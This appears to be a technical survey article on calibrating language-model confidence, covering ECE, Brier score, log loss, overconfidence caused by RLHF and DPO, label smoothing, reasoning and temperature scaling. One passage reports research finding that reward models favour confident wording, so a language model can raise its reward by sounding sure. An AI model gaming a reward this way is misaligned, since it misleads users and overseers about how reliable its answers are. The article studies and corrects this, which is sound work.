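# Calibrating language model confidence with prompt ensembles, and the limits of temperature scaling

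## What it means for a model's confidence to be calibrated

A language model continues a text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). When the text ends in a question, these probabilities give the model's confidence in each possible answer. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Many models are poorly calibrated, usually because they are overconfident, with confidence higher on average than accuracy. Two corrections take little computation and work on a model that is already trained. Temperature scaling rescales the scores behind the model's probabilities by a single number, which a developer fits on questions with known answers. A prompt ensemble asks the model the same question in several wordings and combines the resulting probabilities.

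*Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of calibration to weather forecasting and reproduces a table from 1920 that sorts 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, which is 53%, so forecasts in that range were a little too low. Calibration is a property of a collection of predictions, so one wrong answer at 80% confidence does not make a model miscalibrated, just as a dry day after an 80% forecast of rain does not make the forecast wrong. A model can also be calibrated on one collection of predictions and miscalibrated on another. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (Ferrer and Ramos, 2024) includes this dependence in its definition of calibration.

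### Reading confidence from the answer letters

Most of the evidence on calibrating language models comes from multiple-choice and yes/no questions, where confidence is easiest to measure. The evaluator writes a prompt for the model to continue, using a template with fixed wording and slots for the question and its options. Each option has a letter, and the prompt typically ends with "Answer:". In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) explain that the letters let each option correspond to a single token. Otherwise, the model would split probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", even though they are the same answer.

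For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit. The evaluator keeps the logits of the option letters and turns them into probabilities with the softmax function, which for option k among K options is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

where z is the logit. If A, B, C and D have logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0, their probabilities come out at about 0.61, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08. The model's answer is A and its confidence is 0.61.

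Restricting softmax to the letters discards whatever probability the model gave to other continuations, such as a reply that begins with "The". Some researchers skip this step and use the raw probability of the letter. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, computed the usual measure of miscalibration (ECE, defined below, which runs from 0 to 1) both ways for 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt. The two versions differed by 0.149 on average. For Mistral-7B-Instruct on a sentiment task, under one of the prompts, ECE was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with renormalised ones. Tokenisation also affects the result. *Mind the Gap* (2025) found that joining the space before the letter to the letter in one token, instead of keeping them separate, cut the ECE of Gemma 3 4B on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 fields, from 7.40 to 1.74 percentage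 points. A published calibration figure therefore depends on how the probabilities were obtained as well as on the model.

The procedure also needs access to the logits, which is why so much of the research uses open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, list other signals of confidence, including percentages that a model states in words and behaviour such as hedging. They warn that a model can be well calibrated on one signal and badly calibrated on another. "Confidence" without qualification means the token probability.

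A base model is trained only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is further trained to follow instructions, using example answers, human preferences or both. Users normally interact with it through a chat template, a format that marks which text is the user's and which is the model's. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the two kinds of model in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* and found, like earlier researchers, that instruction tuning raises accuracy and harms calibration.

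### Calibration of the top answer and of every option

The definition in widest use looks only at the option the model picks. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1}$$

where Ŷ is the model's answer, Y the correct one and P̂ the confidence. In words, among all answers given with confidence p, a share p is right.

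A stricter definition also covers the options the model did not pick. Of the options to which it assigns a probability of 0.10, one in ten should be correct. Silva Filho and colleagues describe an even stricter version that conditions on the entire list of probabilities. The definitions are equivalent with two options but differ with four, and researchers do not always make clear which they mean. *Mind the Gap* scores the top answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe using the probabilities of all four options. Kadavath and colleagues draw their calibration charts from every option but compute ECE from the top answer alone.

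### Expected calibration error

Confidence is a continuous number, so two answers rarely share exactly the same value, and no one can check the definition directly. The standard workaround sorts answers into bins of similar confidence and compares confidence with accuracy inside each bin. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

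Here M is the number of bins, N is the number of answers, |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin.

For example, a model might answer 100 questions, 60 with 0.90 confidence and 40 with 0.60 confidence. If it gets 45 of the first group right, its accuracy there is 0.75, and the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.15. If it gets 22 of the second group right, its accuracy is 0.55 and the gap is 0.05. Expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its group's share of the answers, so here it is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

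A reliability diagram plots the same information, with confidence on the horizontal axis, accuracy on the vertical axis, and one point for each bin. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The example has two points, at (0.90, 0.75) and (0.60, 0.55), both below the diagonal. The plain diagram does not show how many answers are in each bin, so some researchers add the counts.

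A model's ECE depends on whether it is computed over every option or only the top answer. Suppose a model always gives its top answer a probability of 0.90, splits the other 0.10 evenly among three options, and gets 75 of 100 questions right. Its top-answer ECE is 0.15. Counting every option gives 400 probabilities. The 100 top answers have the same gap of 0.15. The other 300 options each have a probability of about 0.033, but 25 of them are correct, a rate of about 0.083, so their gap is 0.05. The weighted average is 0.075, half the top-answer ECE. ECE figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if they count the same options.

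Binning can hide miscalibration, because opposite errors within a bin partly cancel. If the model in the 100-answer example had got 26 of its 40 less confident answers right instead of 22, it would be overconfident at 0.90 and underconfident at 0.60. The gaps would be the same size as before, so its ECE would still be 0.11. With all 100 answers in one bin, however, the average confidence would be 0.78 and the accuracy 0.71, so the ECE would be only 0.07. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) proves that, leaving sampling noise aside, binning can lower the apparent error but never raise it.

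Narrow bins avoid the cancelling but leave few answers in each, so noise inflates ECE. A perfectly calibrated model that gives 25 answers at 0.80 usually won't get exactly 20 right. The typical gap from chance alone is about 0.06, and because ECE takes absolute values, these gaps add up across bins. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that this bias is especially large for perfectly calibrated models. There is also no agreed way to set the bins. Karmakar and Chatterjee use ten bins of equal width, *JUCAL* (2026) uses fifteen, and Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. Small differences in ECE between methods deserve some suspicion, especially on small test sets.

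### The forecaster who always states the base rate

Calibration, even when measured perfectly, does not show whether a model's confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning will have an ECE of zero over the long run, but the forecasts won't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Similarly, a model that reported its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer would have an ECE of zero, even though that confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers.

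Calibration does not measure discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means no discrimination, and 1 means perfect ranking. Adding the same amount to every confidence would leave AUROC unchanged but could ruin calibration.

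*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the contrast with a simulation of 100,000 questions whose difficulty varied evenly from trivial to impossible. An estimator that always stated the average accuracy, 0.5, had an ECE of 0.00 and an AUROC of 0.50. Another estimator, which stated each question's true chance of a right answer, had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. ECE alone slightly favors the first estimator, even though the second is far more useful and the first gives no information about which answers are right.

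Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, observed many instruction-tuned models whose confidence was nearly the same on every item. If that confidence happens to be close to the model's average accuracy, ECE looks excellent, so the paper includes calibration plots alongside ECE.

### Brier score and log loss

Two older measures capture calibration and discrimination together. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

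$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Log loss, which many papers write as NLL, is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer:

$$\text{Log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i(\text{true answer})$$

Lower is better for both. When only the top answer matters, the possible outcomes are "right" and "wrong", and a confidence of 0.90 leaves 0.10 for "wrong". Some versions of the Brier score add up the squared differences over all options, and some of these also divide by the number of options, so Brier scores need the same care as ECE.

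Both are strictly proper scoring rules, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability and by no other statement. For the Brier score a line of algebra shows this, and shows where discrimination enters. Suppose a group of answers has accuracy a and the model states p for all of them. The group's average score is

$$a(1-p)^2 + (1-a)p^2 = (p-a)^2 + a(1-a)$$

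The term (p − a)² measures miscalibration and is zero when p equals a. The term a(1 − a) remains even when calibration is perfect. It is largest when half the answers in the group are right and falls to zero as the group's accuracy approaches 0 or 1. A model keeps this term small by separating its right answers from its wrong ones, which is called discrimination. ECE measures only the gap between p and a, and has no term like a(1 − a).

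The table applies this to the 100 answers from the ECE example, of which 67 were right. The first row uses the model's original confidences. The second replaces them all with the base rate, and the third replaces each group's confidence with that group's accuracy.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 for 60 answers, 0.60 for 40 | 0.11 | 0.61 | 0.2260 | 0.670 |
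| 0.67 for all | 0 | 0.50 | 0.2211 | 0.634 |
| 0.75 for 60 answers, 0.55 for 40 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.2115 | 0.613 |

Overconfidence raises the original model's Brier score by 0.0145, enough to make it worse than a forecaster that always predicts the base rate. Correcting the two numbers makes the model better than that forecaster. ECE is zero in both of the lower rows, so it can't be used to distinguish the corrected model from the base-rate forecaster.

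A Brier score is hard to interpret without the base rate. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a rain forest where it rains almost every day, so a constant forecast of 95% earns a low Brier score. Reporting the improvement over a forecaster that always predicts the base rate corrects for this. Ferrer and Ramos instead divide the system's score by that forecaster's score, so a value above 1 means the system does worse than the base-rate forecaster and its owner should recalibrate or discard it. The original model in the table scores 1.02 on this ratio for the Brier score and 1.06 for log loss.

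The Brier score and log loss differ mainly at extreme probabilities. A single answer can add at most 1 to the sum inside the Brier score, whereas log loss becomes infinite if a model gives the true answer a probability of zero. Ferrer and Ramos therefore prefer log loss for high-stakes uses. They also argue that calibration metrics should be used only to diagnose faults during development, not to judge a finished system. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, by contrast, want a calibration score reported with every benchmark result. For choosing between two finished systems, Ferrer and Ramos have the better case, because a proper score gives one answer where ECE and accuracy may conflict. Studying the effect of a particular correction still requires measuring calibration and discrimination separately, because a correction can improve one without changing the other.

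### Acting on a confidence

Calibrated confidence lets someone decide in advance which answers to accept. When confidence is below a chosen level, the model or the software around it can abstain or pass the case to a person. Guo and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic system that hands uncertain cases to doctors. In a chain of automated steps, confidence can determine whether the software acts, asks the user or stops.

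The right confidence threshold for accepting answers depends on the loss from each kind of error. If accepting a wrong answer loses four times as much as setting aside a right one, the break-even point is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8, and answers above it should be accepted. This rule works only if the model's confidence matches how often it is right. In the 100-answer example, the 60 answers at 0.90 clear the threshold although only 75% of them are right. Accepting them gives a loss of 15 × 4 = 60 units, whereas setting them aside would have given a loss of 45.

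## Why instruction tuning and fine-tuning make models overconfident

Language models acquire most of their overconfidence during post-training, which turns a base model into an instruction-tuned one. Post-training typically starts with supervised fine-tuning on example answers and continues with training on human preferences or on rewards for correct answers. Base models, which have only been pre-trained on a large body of text, tend to be fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but post-training usually makes their calibration worse.

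### Why predicting text leads to calibration

Pre-training minimises log loss, and because log loss is a proper scoring rule, overconfidence has a cost. Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.70 on a group of questions and gets 60% of them right. Counting only "right" and "wrong", its average log loss is

$$-(0.6\ln 0.7 + 0.4\ln 0.3) \approx 0.696$$

Lowering the 0.70 to 0.60 would bring the loss down to 0.673.

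Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, explain calibration through simple adjustments to a model's confidence, such as lowering it wherever it is 0.70. They prove that a model's top answers are perfectly calibrated exactly when no such adjustment would reduce its log loss. They then assume that pre-training leaves few such adjustments to make, because a large network should learn such simple rules easily. This assumption has only partial theoretical support, and it requires the test questions to resemble a reasonable share of the pre-training text.

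Their experiments support the conclusion. For each open-ended question, they sampled 50 answers, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. This measure differs from the probability of an answer letter, but the same definition of calibration applies. Across more than 650 evaluations, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, even those with under a billion parameters. Many instruction-tuned models were poorly calibrated, typically because they were overconfident.

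### How much calibration post-training costs

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 became less calibrated after post-training, with its ECE on a subset of MMLU rising from 0.007 to 0.074. Developers rarely publish such comparisons now. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them.

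The GPT-4 comparison doesn't show whether the worse calibration comes from the changed weights or from the chat format. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two on MMLU, using six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They tested each base model with a plain prompt, its tuned version with the same prompt, and the tuned version with its chat template. The table gives results for two of the models and the average of all six.

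| Model | Version | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Base | 74.04 | 0.0572 | 0.1232 |
| | Tuned, plain prompt | 78.60 | 0.0796 | 0.1413 |
| | Tuned, chat template | 79.30 | 0.1087 | 0.1425 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Base | 49.47 | 0.0619 | 0.1971 |
| | Tuned, plain prompt | 56.95 | 0.3835 | 0.3814 |
| | Tuned, chat template | 58.14 | 0.4214 | 0.4161 |
| Average of six | Base | 68.1 | 0.062 | 0.153 |
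| | Tuned, plain prompt | 71.8 | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| | Tuned, chat template | 72.9 | 0.220 | 0.232 |

Tuning alone raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1. The template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 2.7. Both steps worsened ECE and the Brier score for every model, so the added overconfidence outweighed the gain in accuracy.

The damage to calibration varies a great deal. The tuned Gemma 3 4B has an ECE of about 0.42, the same top-answer ECE as a model that assigned 100% confidence to every answer and got 58% right. (The paper describes computing ECE over all four options, but that would give such a model only 0.21, so the reported figures appear to cover only the top answer.) *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions for GPT-4o Mini and 22.7% for GPT-4o, both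 closed models. Confidence cannot rank answers that all score 1.0, so discrimination suffers as well.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a larger jump on factual questions with free-text answers. They put 22,267 questions to five pairs of base and tuned models and took the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities as its confidence. ECE rose in every pair, including from 0.018 to 0.262 for Llama 3.1 8B. Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 points in these tests, which by itself widens the gap between confidence and accuracy.

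They also counted wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95. They attributed most of the increase to the weights, but by their own counts the chat template contributed more than that implies. Llama 3 8B made 18 such errors as a base model, 108 after tuning when given a plain prompt, and 637 with the chat template. The template also added more errors than the weights did for Qwen3 8B, and nearly as many for Mistral 7B. The template therefore seems to have little effect on average calibration on answer letters, but a considerable effect on near-certain errors in free text.

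Fine-tuning can also improve calibration. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) measured calibration before and after fine-tuning in models that take both images and text, and it improved on more datasets than it worsened.

### Confidence in one's own answer

In a second experiment, motivated by the chat format, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with a proposed answer and asked how confident they were that the answer was correct. The answer appeared either in the assistant's message, as if the model had given it, or in the user's. The researchers proposed each of the four options in turn, so the models also rated wrong answers. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the token "true" after asking whether the answer was correct, a percentage stated in words, and a choice from seven phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high".

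Models gave an answer higher confidence when it was presented as their own, in the assistant's message, than when it was in the user's. The average difference was 15.8 points with the "true" token, 18.1 with percentages and 26.8 with phrases. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. Only one of the four options can be correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, it added up to between 198% and 315% for answers in the assistant's message and between 135% and 243% for answers in the user's. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, as did the open-weight models on arithmetic problems and on questions without listed options. Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with their users, would have raised confidence in the user's answers instead.

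The experiment suggests that overconfidence can be reduced without training by copying the model's answer into a user message before asking how likely it is to be right. On average, this lowered ECE by 9.8, 17.9 and 26.1 points for the three methods. Some overconfidence remains, since the totals still exceed 100%.

The experiment isolates the bias well because only the position of the answer changed. The result applies less directly to the probabilities of answer letters, which are measured before the model has given an answer. In a separate test with the "true" token, the chat template raised ECE for three of the six tuned models and lowered it for the other three. Ownership bias may explain the template's 2.7-point effect on MMLU, but no one has shown that it does.

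### Training on rewards and preferences

Researchers have proposed several causes for the larger effect, which comes from the weights. One is that most preference training no longer uses proper scoring rules. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then adjust the language model to earn high rewards. For example, a question might have two options, A with a 60% chance of being right and B with a 40% chance, and a reward of 1 for a right answer. A model that picks A with probability p earns 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) on average, which is highest at p = 1. Under log loss, the best p would be 0.6. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which reduces the push toward p = 1 but does not eliminate it.

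Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, trace overconfidence to a related effect called preference collapse. If people prefer response y_w to response y_l on prompt x, the trained model tends to exaggerate the preference:

$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)+\pi(y_l\mid x)} > P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)$$

The left side is the model's share of probability for the preferred response, and the right side is the proportion of people who prefer it. A response that 70% of people prefer might get 95% of the probability. Xiao and colleagues argue that this overconfidence carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that answer is correct.

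Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses without a reward model, shows how the exaggeration can arise. Its loss for one pair is

$$-\ln \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \ln\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

where π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), and β is a constant that the developer chooses. If a share q of the raters in the training data prefer y_w, the average loss is lowest when σ(βΔ) = q. For a starting model that gave both responses the same probability, this means

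$$\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)} = \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With q = 0.7 and β = 0.1, a common setting, the ratio is about 4,800 to 1. In practice, most pairs are judged only once, which amounts to q = 1, and the loss then has no minimum. Huang, Li and colleagues show that it keeps falling as Δ grows, so training always widens the gap between the two responses.

Two experiments compare training objectives directly. Nakkiran and colleagues tested three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, a supervised fine-tuned version, and a version with DPO applied after supervised fine-tuning. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained the same Qwen3 4B model with different methods on identical data covering all seven test tasks. Supervised fine-tuning gave an ECE of 0.034, against 0.135 for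 reinforcement learning, and DPO behaved much like reinforcement learning. This second experiment shows that supervised training on suitable data removes overconfidence and that more reinforcement learning does not. It does not show that reinforcement learning causes overconfidence, because the starting model had already been trained with it.

These comparisons isolate the objective as a cause, but preference collapse is a more specific claim about how the objective causes overconfidence. The closest test comes from Huang, Li and colleagues, who ran DPO on Mistral 7B for ten passes over the data. The average gap between the two highest logits grew from 3.61 to 4.51, ECE rose from 0.282 to 0.410, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. When they capped how far DPO could push the two responses in a pair apart, the logit gap reached only 3.77, accuracy held at 47.6%, and ECE ended at 0.363.

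The cap's lower ECE could support the mechanism, or it could come entirely from the accuracy the cap preserved. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Adding accuracy back to ECE then gives an average confidence of about 0.84 at the end of both runs, although the cap did cut errors at 0.95 confidence or above from 2,137 to 1,480. Preference collapse fits the data and is mathematically sound, but no experiment has shown how much of the overconfidence on answer letters it causes.

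### Reward models that favour confident wording

The reward model may be another cause of overconfidence. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) examined reward models used with PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, and found that they give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, regardless of the quality of the response. A language model trained against such a reward model can therefore increase its reward by sounding sure.

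The paper tests two fixes. PPO-M includes explicit confidence scores in the reward model's training, so that high stated confidence earns a high reward only when the response is good. PPO-C adjusts each reward according to how it compares with a running average of earlier ones. Both reduced calibration error and performed comparably to ordinary PPO. This is experimental evidence that the reward affects confidence, but it covers only the confidence a model states in words. Models trained with DPO, which uses no reward model, still assign overconfident probabilities to answer letters, so biased reward models cannot be the whole explanation.

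### Supervised fine-tuning on unlike data

In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) found that supervised fine-tuning worsened the calibration of Llama, Gemma and Mistral models on MMLU. They fine-tuned the models on Tulu3, a collection of instructions with example answers. By the argument about proper scoring rules, supervised fine-tuning should be harmless, because it uses log loss, just as pre-training does.

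Differences in training data help explain the conflict. Log loss rewards calibration on the kind of text the model trains on, and a set of example conversations is far narrower than the pre-training text and looks little like an exam. In *Know When You're Wrong*, by contrast, the training data covered the test tasks, and supervised fine-tuning repaired calibration. How well the training data match the test data therefore seems to matter more than whether the model was fine-tuned, although neither paper varied only that match.

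Huang, Lu and Zeng offer a more technical explanation. Earlier work had shown that fine-tuning makes a model's internal features less diverse, and less diverse features loosen a theoretical upper limit on calibration error for unfamiliar data. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it, because a looser limit allows larger errors without showing that they occur.

Their remedy, label smoothing, does have experimental support. Ordinary fine-tuning sets a target probability of 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest, which no finite logits can reach, so training keeps pushing the logits apart. Label smoothing moves a small share s of the target to a uniform distribution over all K possibilities:

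$$t_{\text{correct}} = 1 - s + \frac{s}{K}, \qquad t_{\text{other}} = \frac{s}{K}$$

With four possibilities (K = 4) and s = 0.1, the targets are 0.925 and 0.025. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds the others by ln(0.925/0.025), or about 3.6, and a larger gap would increase it. In a language model, K is the size of the vocabulary. Smoothing during fine-tuning on Tulu3 reduced calibration error in all the models, with a negligible effect on accuracy.

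Label smoothing helped less in smaller models. In the Llama 3 family, the benefit was clear at 8 billion parameters but slight at 1 billion. Huang, Lu and Zeng attribute this to the small models' narrow internal layers, which limit how sharply they can concentrate probability over a large vocabulary. Smoothing therefore has less overconfidence to prevent in these models.

### Reasoning before answering

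Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, disturbs calibration in a different way. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pre-training can correct a model's confidence only if the model can predict at the outset how likely it is to end up with each answer. That is easy for "What is the capital of France?" but hard for a mathematics problem, where the model reasons to find an answer it could not have given immediately.

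They tested this by training a small add-on for each of several Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, the distribution of the model's own final answers. Models were better calibrated when they could learn to predict their answers more accurately. This correlation across models and answer styles supports the account but doesn't prove it.

The resulting error is often underconfidence, unlike in the rest of this section. On school arithmetic problems, base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident because their most common answer was almost always right but could make up only a modest share of the 50 samples. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were also underconfident on these problems, but they were overconfident on competition-level ones.

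Calibration also depends on when confidence is measured. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compares confidence before and after a model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning produced poorly calibrated confidence before reasoning, but the strongest signal afterwards of which completed attempts to trust. On-policy distillation trains a student model using a teacher's feedback on the student's own outputs. A model trained this way had inverse calibration after reasoning, so discarding its low-confidence attempts made the combined answers worse. A model's calibration on direct answers is therefore a poor guide to its calibration after reasoning.

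### Repairing calibration by further training

Most users receive a model only after its preference training, when they can no longer change the reward or the original fine-tuning data. Xiao and colleagues therefore started with four finished models, one aligned with RLHF and three with DPO. All four were poorly calibrated. They trained these models further on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a medical exam and a science quiz. They left out Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B because it was already decently calibrated.

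Calibration-aware fine-tuning, in its basic form, is ordinary supervised training on the letter of the correct answer. Adding an explicit penalty for miscalibration made little difference, so the reported results omit it. Log loss on suitable questions was enough, which agrees with the result in *Know When You're Wrong*.

The table compares its top-answer ECE with that of temperature scaling. "Same sources" means 2,000 other questions from the three training sources, and "new source" means 2,000 questions from ARC-Challenge, a science benchmark not used in training.

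| Model | Test questions | Original | Temperature scaling | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | Same sources | 0.1953 | 0.1126 | 0.0239 |
| | New source | 0.1212 | 0.0679 | 0.0688 |
| Vicuna 7B | Same sources | 0.1422 | 0.0598 | 0.0379 |
| | New source | 0.0852 | 0.0224 | 0.0331 |
| Olmo 2 7B | Same sources | 0.1555 | 0.0665 | 0.0544 |
| | New source | 0.1325 | 0.1160 | 0.0225 |
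| Mistral 7B | Same sources | 0.2010 | 0.0802 | 0.0651 |
| | New source | 0.1318 | 0.0991 | 0.0424 |

Fine-tuning reduced ECE on familiar sources from 14–20% to 2–7% and beat temperature scaling on all four models, though the margin was large only for Llama. On the new source, fine-tuning did worse than temperature scaling for Vicuna, about the same for Llama, and much better for the other two models. Temperature scaling had the lower error for all four models on familiar sources under a measure that checks the probabilities for each option letter separately. These results favor fine-tuning for anyone who needs only the confidence of the chosen answer, but the case is weaker for anyone who uses the whole distribution.

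Fine-tuning also raised accuracy on familiar sources by 1 to 4 points, which temperature scaling cannot do because it never changes the chosen answer. The recalibrated models largely kept the benefits of preference training, winning between 46% and 62% of comparisons against their originals with GPT-4 as the judge. However, this method requires access to the weights and another round of training. Kadavath and colleagues had earlier found that simply changing the temperature largely corrected the calibration of one RLHF model.

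### Whether high accuracy can rule out calibration

A second version of the method also trains on the text of the questions. It raised the Llama model's accuracy on familiar sources from 62% to 83%, but its ECE was 0.090 even with an explicit penalty for miscalibration. Xiao and colleagues explain the difference with a theory of two regimes. They define a target model as the most accurate of all models with an ECE of zero. A model no more accurate than the target is in the "calibratable" regime and can reach perfect calibration without losing accuracy, while a more accurate model is in the "non-calibratable" regime, where Xiao and colleagues hold that perfect calibration is impossible.

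The forecaster who always states the base rate is a counterexample. If the Llama model with 83% accuracy kept all its answers but gave each one a confidence of 0.83, and divided the remaining 0.17 equally among the other three options, its accuracy would still be 83% and its top-answer ECE would be zero. A target model with lower accuracy would contradict the definition of the target, because this altered model would beat it while meeting the same condition. The same construction works at any accuracy above chance, so no model can be in the non-calibratable regime.

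The idea still fails under a stricter definition of calibration. We can take all the questions that the model answers with A and replace its probabilities with how often A, B, C and D are actually correct on those questions, then do the same for the other letters. The new probabilities are calibrated for every option. Accuracy cannot fall, because the new top answer in each group is the letter most often correct there. This argument would fail only if language models could not represent such simple probabilities, but the paper's own bounds assume that a model can represent any distribution.

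Xiao and colleagues observed a trade-off in their training procedure, where pushing for accuracy left the model overconfident. Their theory turns this trade-off into an impossibility by requiring only an ECE of zero, which even the uninformative constant 0.83 can meet. The theory does not address the harder question of whether a highly accurate model can be calibrated and still separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

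## What one temperature can and cannot repair

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, the temperature, before applying softmax. Guo and colleagues made it the standard correction for neural networks in 2017, but *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea to the statistician D. R. Cox, who estimated the same parameter in 1958 to test whether yes/no forecasts were calibrated.

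### Dividing the logits

With temperature T, the probability of option k becomes

$$p_k(T) = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Higher temperatures make them more equal, and lower temperatures move the top option's probability toward 1. In the earlier example with logits of 2, 1, 0 and 0, T = 2 lowers the top probability from 0.61 to 0.43 and raises the others to 0.26, 0.16 and 0.16.

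Some commercial services return probabilities but hide the logits. The formula then becomes

$$p_k(T) = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} p_j^{1/T}}$$

This gives exactly the same result, because the logarithms of the probabilities differ from the logits only by a constant, and softmax cancels constants. But the probabilities need enough decimal places. One raised to any power is still one, so no temperature can lower a reported confidence of exactly 1.0, which GPT-4o Mini often gives.

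For a yes/no question, temperature scaling divides the log odds by T:

$$\ln\frac{p(T)}{1-p(T)} = \frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

### Fitting the temperature

To choose T, a developer runs the model once on each question in a calibration set, where the answers are known, and picks the temperature with the lowest log loss. Other temperatures can be tried by redoing the division, without rerunning the model.

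The search is easy. Mattei and Loureiro write the loss in terms of the inverse temperature c = 1/T and prove that it is convex, which means that its graph is bowl-shaped and has no false minima. From their results, the slope of the loss over n questions is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{dc} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\bar{z}_i - z_{i,y_i}\right)$$

Here z̄_i is the average of question i's logits, weighted by the model's current probabilities, and the other term is the logit of the correct answer. An overconfident model puts too much weight on its highest logits, so z̄_i is too large on average. The slope is then positive, and lowering c (raising T) reduces the loss. At the minimum, the average of z̄_i over questions equals the average logit of the correct answer. The second derivative is the average variance of the logits, which cannot be negative, so the loss is convex.

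The fit fails if the model answers every question in the calibration set correctly. Sharpening the probabilities then always lowers the loss, so the best temperature is zero and the rescaled model is certain of everything. This can easily happen with a small set. A model with 95% accuracy has about a 36% chance of answering 20 questions in a row correctly. Mattei and Loureiro suggest requiring the temperature to be at least 1, or adding a small penalty to the loss. The lower bound is safe for overconfident models but prevents any correction of underconfident ones.

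### Why the answer never changes

Dividing all the logits by one positive number preserves their order, so the model's answers and accuracy don't change. Guo and colleagues also tried a more flexible correction, matrix scaling, which replaces the logits z with Wz + b, where W is a matrix and b is a list of constants. It has many more parameters to fit and can change the model's answers.

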